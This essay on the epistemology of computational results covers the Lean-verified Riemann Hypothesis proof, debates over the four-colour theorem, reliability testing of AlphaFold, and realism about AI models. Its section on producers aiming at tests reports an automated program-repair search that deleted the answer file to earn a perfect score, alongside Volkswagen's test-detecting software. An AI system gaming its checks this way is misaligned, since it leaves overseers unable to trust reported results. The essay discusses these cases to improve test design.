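Alpöge posted his proof on 20 November 2026 with a four-page note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In the note, Alpöge writes that he and Claude had formalised the arguments "without assumptions". HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the proof's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, reviewers could take weeks to examine the theorem's statement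 and look for hidden assumptions.

The Lean and Mathlib communities took a day to check the proof. On 21 November they published a joint statement, which the two main organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct".

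Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and dozens of other people compiled them too. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Lean's list of axioms would also show any use of `sorry`, so this rules out unproved steps. ENTER.CO reports that a rebuild on an isolated machine with no network connection reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof exactly, which would be very unlikely if a fault in one computer had affected the result.

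Several other programs then checked the proof. HeadTopics reports that nanoda, a checker written in the programming language Rust, took about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three. Lean4lean stopped on five of the files because they exceeded a limit on the number of computing steps, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science. When ENTER.CO published its report on 22 November, Lean's official kernel had accepted every file separately but was still checking the complete export.

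All the checkers implement the same logic, so if that logic were inconsistent, they could all work perfectly and still accept a false theorem. Adding more checkers of the same kind would not rule this out. Understanding AI omits this possibility when it concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all of these programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. Mint reports that two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof (ENTER.CO names nanoda instead of con-ron). These formal proofs help, but they need assumptions of their own, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have always had to accept some foundation without proof, though, and the Riemann proof requires no unusual assumptions.

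The last check was easier because Alpöge did not write the formal statement. Mathlib already had a one-line version, produced by the project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In words, the statement is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The textbook version doesn't need to exclude 1, because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean has to assign it one, so the formal statement excludes that point.

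People had time to examine this line before anything depended on it. Loeffler and Stoll's project also used the library's definitions to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet's about primes, which would have been hard if the definitions were badly wrong. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the statement in Mathlib. Sutherland tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

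The certificate is narrower than some news coverage suggests. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026) says that it covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves a generalised version for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. That version is in Sutherland's log but not in the certificate, and unwire.hk notes that it does not extend to the wider classes of L-functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures. The certificate doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true or settle who gets the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize.

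No one certified that the code was well written, either. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," Alpöge wrote on X on 23 November, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. In the same post he apologised for a joke in his note about a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure that newspapers around the world had repeated as fact. He said he finds large numbers funny and had not expected anyone to take it literally. The joke did not affect the checks, which only concerned the code, but it shows how little a reader could learn about the proof from its author's description, and why a check that ignores the description is so useful.

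### OpenAI's release of hundreds of manuscripts

In October 2026, a few weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Understanding AI puts the number of significant results at 706 and reports that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". Many, but not all, of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). It has since withdrawn some of the manuscripts.

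A manuscript without a Lean proof needs referees. Twelve referees could not finish checking Hales and Ferguson's very long proof in four years, and mathematicians now had hundreds of papers to examine at once. AI-written arguments can also be hard to referee because they look competent throughout. A human author's clumsy writing or odd choice of method sometimes alerts a referee to a weak step, but these signs may be missing when a language model has written everything in the same confident style.

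Formal proofs remove most of this work, but people still have to read the statements. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case, because it is famous and its formal statement had been in a public library for some time. For most new research results, someone has to write the formal statement, often along with new definitions. If the same AI system writes both the statement and the proof, a misunderstanding in one can carry over to the other. Carefully reading the formal statements of hundreds of results would be far less work than refereeing the proofs, but it would require mathematicians who know each subject well.

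In August 2026 Anthropic had checked a smaller result by both human review and formal proof. According to its post, Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate its findings. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the mathematics to understand what was new, while Claude and another staff member produced a Lean version that passed comparator. For the Riemann hypothesis, only the formal check was complete when the certificate appeared.

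### Tymoczko's argument about the four-colour theorem

Philosophers began arguing about proofs that nobody can survey in the 1970s, because of the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of regions. A computer then verified that each arrangement is *reducible*, meaning that a map containing it can be shrunk so that any four-colouring of the smaller map yields a four-colouring of the original. The smaller map has a four-colouring, since the original was the smallest map without one. So the original has one too, which is a contradiction.

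Anyone can follow this strategy, but no human has gone through all the computer's work. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that this made the theorem unlike any before it. He thought traditional proofs are convincing, can in principle be written in a formal system, and are *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through them from beginning to end. Appel and Haken's proof is not surveyable. Mathematicians accept the part done by computer because of the program's output, and their reasons for trusting that output include facts about electronics and programming. Tymoczko considered this equivalent to relying on an experiment. He concluded that calling the result a theorem changes the meaning of "proof" and lets empirical evidence into mathematics.

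Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Martian mathematicians. One of them, Simon, is a genius who proves many important results. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check, and the other Martians get used to accepting "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko asked how appealing to a computer differs from appealing to Simon. He allowed that people have better evidence that computers are reliable, but that evidence still comes from experience.

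Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. A proof is a series of steps in which each follows from earlier ones. A proof too long to survey is hard to check, but that difficulty doesn't affect whether it is correct. Computers give mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the concept of proof. Mathematicians had already extended their abilities with pencil and paper, since few people can follow a long calculation in their head.

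Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with Tymoczko that the proof of the four-colour theorem has an empirical element, but denied that this was new. In *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), they pointed out that ordinary proofs often include calculations. Accepting a calculation requires believing that the method is sound, and that the person or machine followed it and reported the result correctly. These beliefs are just as necessary when a person multiplies two large numbers by hand, and people make more slips than computers. If relying on a calculation makes a theorem empirical, then much of mathematics was empirical centuries before the 1976 proof.

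In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge questioned whether relying on a computer makes mathematical knowledge empirical. A student needs eyesight to read a proof in a textbook, but her eyesight only gives her access to the justification for the theorem and is not part of it. Burge argued that people are similarly entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, without first having evidence of its track record, unless they have reason to doubt it. If the source's grounds are purely mathematical, someone who relies on it can have knowledge that does not rest on experience. He thought this could hold for computers as well as for colleagues.

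Teller seems right about what a proof is. The formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005 gave people better grounds for thinking that Appel and Haken had had a proof all along, rather than turning an experiment into one. But Tymoczko described accurately how people come to trust such a proof, and the Riemann case supports him. Sutherland and others repeated the run on different machines, compared the outputs byte by byte and used programs that were unlikely to share a fault. This is very much what experimenters do when they replicate a result. Detlefsen and Luker can accept this and add that careful people have always checked important calculations more than once.

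Burge's argument fits the Riemann case less well. Hardly anyone accepted the proof by default on Claude's word or Alpöge's, and this caution was reasonable because language models produce many plausible arguments that turn out to be wrong. One might still be entitled to rely on a proof checker in the way Burge describes, but mathematicians wanted, and were given, evidence that the checkers worked.

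### When no human devised the strategy

Both sides of the debate about the four-colour theorem could assume that people had planned the proof. Appel and Haken knew why checking their list of arrangements was enough, and the computer only did the checking. Hales and Ferguson likewise designed their argument, and their programs worked through its cases. With the Riemann hypothesis, however, the machine contributed part of the plan.

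It is hard to say how large a part Claude played. Alpöge chose the approach described in his note himself. He wanted to adapt a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved an analogous statement in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses a technique from calculus that has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge thought a chain of transformations called theta lifts might replace it, and Claude then proposed how long the chain should be. In a footnote, Alpöge warns that his account of Claude's part comes from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

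Teller's reply still holds after this change. Whether each step follows from earlier ones does not depend on who chose the steps, and the kernel checks a proof term the same way wherever it came from. In one respect the Riemann proof was easier to check than the four-colour proof of 1976. When Appel and Haken's program reported that an arrangement was reducible, readers had to trust a program written for that purpose. Claude's output contains every logical step, so mathematicians can check it with a general-purpose program they have already used on many other theorems.

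Detlefsen and Luker's reply also holds if it is applied to the checker's calculation rather than the search for a proof. They require a reason to believe that the method is sound. Nobody can give such a reason for a language model's search method, which isn't sound anyway, since many of its attempts fail. But mathematicians don't have to trust the search, because they rely on the checker. People designed the checker's method, can explain it, and in some cases have proved it correct.

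These replies all concern whether a theorem is true and how people can know it. Mathematicians also learned what a proof was about from its human strategy, and a certificate doesn't replace that. Someone who has never read the four-colour program can still explain in a paragraph why the theorem holds if every case passes the check, and can ask whether the same approach would work for maps on the surface of a doughnut. Nobody could do this for the Riemann proof on the day it was certified.

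A project that the mathematician Peter Scholze began in 2020 shows that people can check a proof without understanding all of it. He was not completely certain of a theorem he and Dustin Clausen had proved, and he challenged others to verify it by machine. A team led by Johan Commelin did so with only minor corrections. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how the team used Lean as a guide to verify and even simplify the proof without fully understanding it. But Scholze had devised the argument, so the team could ask him what a step was for, and he could judge whether a correction affected the main idea.

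Large formalisation projects often begin with a blueprint, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of every formal statement and how they depend on one another. Alex Kontorovich, who designed the blueprint for a theorem about how primes thin out among larger numbers, says that software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could volunteer to prove one of its goals. They didn't need to know the whole proof because somebody else had divided it into sensible parts.

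Alpöge released no comparable human-readable guide with his 175,187 files. Lean could have generated a complete list of which statements depend on which, but it would not have separated the few important ideas from the routine steps, or from material the proof doesn't need. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The checkers had accepted all 17 million lines of the original without indicating that most of them were unnecessary.

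## Testing a predictive model that gives no reasons

Lean's kernel can check a very long proof because the file contains every step. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without giving an argument for it, so biologists can only check its predictions against experimental results. Trust in such a model depends mostly on its *reliability*, meaning how often its outputs are correct over a stated range of cases.

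### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that scientists can have good reason to believe a simulation's results without surveying the steps that produced them. They are responding to the scepticism that Humphreys's idea of essential opacity can lead to. No human can survey the steps of a large simulation, so if scientists must do so before believing a result, nobody has good reason to believe what large simulations predict. Durán and Formanek's theory, *computational reliabilism*, adapts a proposal by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

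By Durán and Formanek's definition, a person is justified in believing a proposition about a simulation's results if the belief results from a reliable computer simulation. Goldman compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may produce one good cup by luck, but a reliable machine's next cup will probably be good too. The person drinking the coffee doesn't have to know what happens inside the machine.

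S still needs some evidence that the simulation is reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four sources of it. One is testing, which includes *verification* (checking that the program solves its equations correctly) and *validation* (checking that its outputs match measurements). Researchers can also build several different models and see whether they agree, or look at which techniques have worked or failed in the past. The fourth source, expert judgement, is weaker because experts can be idiosyncratic, although climate scientists rely on it heavily where data are scarce.

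In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. Technical indicators include error rates and performance on unfamiliar data. Scientific indicators concern whether the program uses sound concepts and fits with established knowledge. Social indicators include replication and debate among researchers. Durán says that no single indicator guarantees reliability, and he offers no general way to weigh the indicators against each other or to decide how much evidence is enough.

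Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require a researcher who relies on a test to have reasons to think that the test is reliable. For example, nobody should trust a run of Schelling's segregation model if the random-number generator that places the coins doesn't produce random numbers. Each reason then needs a further reason, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends. This problem isn't limited to predictive models, since mathematicians who trust Lean's logic face it too.

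### Reliable on which cases?

According to *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), the probability that a belief based on a model's output is true equals the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". But any case belongs to many sets. An enzyme from a soil bacterium is a protein, a bacterial enzyme, and perhaps a protein with few known relatives, and AlphaFold's accuracy may differ between these sets. Philosophers call the question of which set to use the *reference class problem*. Narrowing the set to that one enzyme doesn't help, because the accuracy is then either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which.

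A model's average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. A diagnostic model that was right for 891 of 900 patients in one group and 59 of 100 in another would be right 95% of the time overall, but that figure is of little use to a patient in the smaller group. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, similarly warn that a person and an AI system making decisions together may do better than either alone on the whole dataset, but not for every subgroup.

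Durán defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, rather than as a tally of past successes. This definition covers cases that haven't happened yet, but someone still has to decide which range is appropriate. There is probably no general way to decide, but people can name the range for a particular use before they test the model, and claim reliability only within that range.

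*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* argues that computational reliabilism fails for AlphaFold. When nobody has determined a protein's structure, there are no measurements to compare with the prediction, no theory of folding to derive it from, and no expert who could tell that it is wrong. The paper adds that a good record isn't enough to know that a particular prediction is correct, just as knowing that only one lottery ticket in a million wins isn't enough to know that your own ticket will lose.

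The comparison with the lottery is fair, and it matters for what scientists may believe, but the paper underrates validation. Although researchers can't check every new prediction, they can check a sample of predictions for proteins whose structures were unknown when the program predicted them. If the sample resembles the other predictions, its error rate is good evidence of theirs.

### Designing the test

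Testers should first write down what the model is for, which inputs it will receive, what counts as a correct output, and how much error its users can tolerate. A predicted protein structure may be accurate enough to show which family the protein belongs to but too rough for designing a drug. If nobody sets these criteria before the test, a developer can look at the results and then pick the group of cases on which the model did best.

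The test should also be *blind*, meaning that whoever makes the predictions has no access to the answers. Questions that nobody has published an answer to are safest, because hidden answers can get out. *Leakage* occurs when information about the test answers reaches a model during training. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Leakage often has mundane causes, such as including scans of the same patient in both the training data and the test data, or filling in missing values using the whole dataset before splitting it.

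Testing a model only on cases newer than its training data rules out exact copies of the training examples, but near-duplicates are harder to exclude. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, tested programs that predict how small molecules attach to proteins. They used about 2,600 structures published after the programs' training data ended. The programs did much better on structures that resembled their training examples than on unfamiliar ones.

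A model can also pick up an irrelevant cue that happens to match the answers. Durán discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. It scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than tossing a coin. This suggests that something in the original photographs distinguished the two groups, but it doesn't show what that was. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a university course on misleading uses of data, suggested that it might be a faint smile on the faces of the non-criminals.

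Durán himself objects that what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection with what researchers know about either. The model would be unreliable by his scientific indicators, whatever its score. This requirement to fit existing knowledge is a useful safeguard when a developer claims to predict something that no plausible mechanism links to the inputs. But it could also count against a real discovery that nobody can explain yet, so a poor fit seems a better reason to run more tests than to reject a model outright.

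Even an honest test on familiar cases gives little evidence of how a model will perform under a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases developers used to train or test it and the cases users give it. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched what local doctors thought best. This disagreement doesn't prove that the program was wrong, since treatment standards differ between countries, but hospitals there couldn't rely on its American record. Testers should therefore include cases that differ from the training data in known ways, such as patients from another hospital, and report those results separately.

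A model's score also needs a simple baseline for comparison. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies in which complex machine learning models seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The advantage disappeared once they corrected errors caused by leakage. But beating a baseline isn't enough. Ferrario and colleagues point out that an unskilled person and an inaccurate model may do better together than either does alone and still do badly.

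Testing has to continue once people start using the model. Ferrario and colleagues note that measures of accuracy depend on the true answers, which nobody has when making a decision. Users therefore need to find out the true answers later for at least a sample of cases, and watch for changes in the inputs. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Samuel Finlayson and colleagues describe how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis warning model in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the model was producing false alerts even though nobody had altered it. Someone also has to repeat the tests whenever developers alter a model, because the old version's record is only partial evidence about the new one.

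### AlphaFold at CASP

AlphaFold's reputation rests largely on its results in CASP, a protein structure prediction competition held every two years since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just determined but not published, or will soon determine. Competitors receive only each protein's amino acid sequence and submit predicted structures, which independent assessors compare with the experimental ones.

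The main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors line up the predicted structure with the experimental one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that are within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their experimental positions. They repeat this for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and average the four percentages. Until 2016 the best teams scored about 40 on the hardest targets. The first AlphaFold raised this to nearly 60 in 2018. In 2020, according to DeepMind's announcement, AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87 on the hardest.

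*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (John Jumper and colleagues, 2021) also gives the typical error as a distance. AlphaFold2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure.

The evidence for AlphaFold is about as good as evidence for an opaque model gets, because the task was clear, the answers were unpublished, and rival methods were tested on the same targets. AlphaFold also gives each part of a structure a confidence score, and Jumper and colleagues showed that these scores track the actual errors fairly well. This partly answers the worry about single cases, because a biologist can check how often predictions with a given level of confidence are right, instead of relying on one average for all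 proteins.

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* reports that most scientists who use AlphaFold take its structures at face value. In drug discovery, researchers may design molecules to fit a predicted structure, then test only the molecules in the laboratory. If a molecule works, that is some evidence that the structure was right, but it could fail for many reasons other than a wrong structure. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2023), whom the paper cites as sceptics, argue that experimental confirmation is still necessary.

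CASP has mostly tested the programs on natural proteins, and they do worse when researchers alter a protein in ways that evolution hasn't. In *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?*, Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters (2022) looked at single amino acid changes that disrupt a protein's structure, according to experiments. AlphaFold2 predicted much the same structures with or without the changes.

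In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill (2025) made more drastic changes to CDK2, a human enzyme that binds the small molecule ATP. In one test they replaced all the amino acids around the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the binding site. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still mostly placed ATP where it sits in the natural enzyme.

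Nobody measured what ATP would do with these altered enzymes, and the programs had to give it some position. Still, physics gives strong reasons to expect a change, and the predictions hardly changed. The programs seem to have relied more on the enzyme's resemblance to known examples than on the forces between atoms. That works well for natural proteins, because related proteins usually have similar structures. It is much riskier for a protein engineer, whose job is to make changes not found in nature.

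### How many cases are enough

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of cases. The probability that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could still be after such a run, testers conventionally reject any value that would make the run less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

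If a model passes all 300 of its tests, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

Jumper and colleagues' CASP results cover 87 protein domains, the units into which assessors divide larger proteins. Even if AlphaFold2 had made no serious error on any of them, the upper limit on its rate of serious errors would be 3/87, or about 3.4%. Among 200 million predicted structures, that would allow up to nearly 7 million bad ones, though the true number could be far smaller. At roughly a hundred targets every two years, CASP would need about six centuries to supply 30,000 cases. Researchers can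 collect cases faster by freezing a model and comparing its predictions with the more than 10,000 experimental structures that laboratories publish each year.

The formula also assumes that the test cases are independent and are drawn from the range in which people will use the model. If 300 test proteins belong to 30 families, and the model is either right or wrong about a whole family, testers have only 30 independent cases, and the limit is about 10%. Testing more natural proteins would not show how accurate the model is on altered ones.

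### Checks that fail together

A second check reduces the risk of missing an error much less when both checkers can miss errors for the same reason. If two checkers each miss 1% of errors independently, both miss 0.01 × 0.01 of them, or 1 in 10,000 (0.01%). Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as a mistake in data that both use. Both then miss 0.1% of errors for that reason alone. Each misses a further 0.9% independently, so both miss another 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, by chance. The total is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the figure for independent checkers.

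Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps. Three independent checkers would all fail in one case in a million, but three checkers with the common fault would all fail in at least 0.1% of cases. It is also hard to learn from experience how many faults two checkers share. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a joint failure rate of 0.11% would require testing both on about 2,700 cases with known answers without a single joint failure.

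Doboszewski and Elder would trust an opaque method in astronomy only where other methods provide independent checks, so their standard depends on what counts as independent. Durán and Formanek's example of agreement between models is a pair of simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions connected by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the regional model had 5% to 10% more people infected.

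The agreement between the two simulations is good evidence that the timing doesn't depend on how the modellers represented the population. But both used the same initial and boundary conditions, so if the researchers had been wrong about how the outbreak began, the simulations could have agreed on the wrong date. Two protein models trained on the same public database could also share errors, especially if their developers used the same kind of network. An experiment on the protein is a much better second check, because it is unlikely to go wrong for the same reason.

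### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A strict test of accuracy can miss a lot. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The model had to predict each planet's next position, a week or six months later. It predicted the positions accurately but produced nonsensical forces.

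On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the planets' positions that the predictions account for, so 1 would be perfect. A high R² is easy to get here because planets don't move far between observations. Predicting that each planet stays where it is gives an R² above 0.998. The transformer's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

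Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned anything like Newtonian mechanics, in which the masses, relative positions and velocities determine what happens next. A model that had learned to rely on these quantities should need few examples to learn a new task that depends on them. The researchers made 100 such small tasks and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The copies often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

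For the force test, the researchers gave the model correct values for thousands of solar systems. Newton's formula makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The nonsensical laws came from a program that searches for formulas to fit the model's answers. On five samples of new cases, it found five different formulas, some of which left out the distance. When the researchers gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's formula every time, so the task was feasible for a method that used the right quantities.

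Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and calculating a gravitational force requires a good measure of distance. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, used simpler data with one planet per star, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

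They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100, they could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, but the forces less well. With only two, the reverse was true. They compare the first network to Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, and the second to Newton, who explained them by a force. The Keplerian network made more accurate predictions, because fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected the Newtonian one.

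These results show that a transformer can avoid the original failure. They are weaker evidence that either network worked the way Kepler or Newton did. Vafa and colleagues point out that researchers can sometimes read a quantity from a network's activity even though the network doesn't use it to produce its output. Liu and colleagues, like the physicists in Boge's collider example, knew which quantities to look for.

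If a model has predicted orbits accurately, that is a reason to use it for more orbits of the same kind, but not to work out how a spacecraft will move after firing its engine, which requires knowing how forces change motion.

The gap can have practical effects even in a simple game. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on transcripts of the board game Othello, and more than 99% of the networks' top-ranked moves were legal. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but recovered enough of the board to get the set of legal moves right. Networks that did better on the researchers' test of what they had learned also tended to do better on new tasks that depended on the whole board, such as telling which player had more pieces.

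### When the producer aims at the test

Passing a test is evidence for a model only because a bad model would probably have failed. Suppose half of all developers have a good model, which passes a certain test 95% of the time, and the other half have a useless one, which passes 5% of the time. If each developer tests their model once, 95% of the models that pass are good.

If every developer can try 20 variants and submit one that passes, a developer with useless models has a 64% chance of at least one lucky pass (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming that the variants succeed or fail independently. Developers with good models almost always pass. Only about 61% of the submitted models are now good, although the test is the same and nobody has cheated. Durán similarly writes that people can manufacture high accuracy relatively easily by selecting the data and adjusting the settings they choose before training,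 such as the number of layers in a network.

Machine learning makes this worse, because training is a search for whatever raises a score, and it can find faults in the scoring that no person had noticed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) collects many examples. In one, researchers used an automated search to repair a faulty program and scored each attempt by comparing its output with a file of correct answers. The search produced a program that deleted the file and output nothing, so the comparison found no difference and gave a perfect score.

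A product can also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. Regulators could have repeated the test thousands of times without finding the problem. The 3/n rule fails here because it assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of ordinary use. A second test may not help if the producer has optimised for both, because both can then fail for the same reason. A proof checker is less exposed to these problems because it examines every step instead of a sample.

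CASP's design protects against some of this. Nobody can train a model on structures that no laboratory has published, and the organisers, not the competitors, choose the targets. Other testers can copy these features by using new cases each time, limiting the number of attempts and preventing the producer from influencing the scoring. A developer could still optimise for the kind of case that a competition uses, so testers also need to check things that the usual score doesn't measure. Vafa and colleagues did this when they tested a model of orbits on forces. But once developers expect that test, they can add forces to the training data, and a correct answer will no longer show that the model learned about gravity from orbits.

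## What success entitles scientists to believe, and whom they trust

Tests have shown that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins very accurately. Biologists may still wonder whether this means it captures something true about how proteins fold. Long before anyone trained a neural network, philosophers were arguing about what the success of a scientific theory shows.

### The no-miracles argument

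Scientific realists think that the best theories are at least roughly true, including their claims about things nobody can see, such as electrons. Their best-known argument, which Hilary Putnam made in 1975, is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. If nothing like electrons existed, it would be an astonishing coincidence that theories about them keep predicting new observations correctly. In *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) ask whether the same reasoning works for AI models.

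The argument from a theory's success to its truth fails if people apply it to a single theory and ignore how rare true theories might be. Suppose 90% of roughly true theories make successful predictions and only 10% of the others do. If one in 1,000 candidate theories is roughly true, then fewer than 1% of the successful theories are roughly true, because false theories that happen to succeed far outnumber true ones.

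Rowbottom and colleagues therefore adopt a version that Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2018, which starts from how often theories in a field succeed. Suppose a field has 1,000 theories and 300 of them succeed. If, as before, 90% of roughly true theories succeed and 10% of the others do, the number of roughly true theories, x, must satisfy 0.9x + 0.1(1,000 − x) = 300, which gives x = 250. Of those 250, 225 succeed, so 75% of the 300 successful theories are roughly true, even though most theories in the field fail.

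An AI model doesn't contain a theory in any obvious sense, because nobody can find sentences in its weights that could be true or false. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that a map can be accurate without being a set of sentences, so they describe models as "accurate" instead of "approximately true". Boge objects that nothing inside a network literally represents anything unless a person interprets it that way. But brain cells seem to represent things without anyone interpreting them, and under the leading naturalistic theories of how they do so, a network's internal states could represent things too.

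Scientists also rarely get a prediction from a theory alone. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier predicted the position of an unseen planet, Neptune, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Besides Newton's law of gravitation, he used estimated masses, an idealised model of the solar system, mathematical approximations and the Titius–Bode law, a rule about the spacing of planets that is far from true in general. Rowbottom and colleagues conclude that a successful prediction supports the overall accuracy of everything used to make it. A network's internal workings can be accurate in this sense even if they contain no theory.

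They claim only that the two arguments either both succeed or both fail. A realist who relies on the no-miracles argument should also think that successful AI models represent their subject matter accurately. An opponent who finds that conclusion absurd can treat it as a reason to reject the no-miracles argument.

### Other explanations of a model's success

Bas van Fraassen, a leading opponent of realism, thinks it is no miracle that current theories predict well, because scientists throw out the ones that don't. Training similarly moves a network away from parameter values that give bad predictions. Realists often answer with a comparison by Jarrett Leplin. Tough qualifying rounds explain why all the Wimbledon finalists are good at tennis, but they don't explain what makes any particular finalist so good. Rowbottom and colleagues make the same point about AlphaFold. If it had come into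 existence in its present state without any training, it would predict protein structures just as well, so something about that state must explain its success.

AlphaFold could succeed even if its parameters captured only resemblances among natural proteins and nothing about how they fold. Many scientific realists give the most weight to novel predictions, such as Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune, a planet nobody had known existed. A test protein that is new to AlphaFold may still have close relatives in the training data, which would make a correct prediction less surprising.

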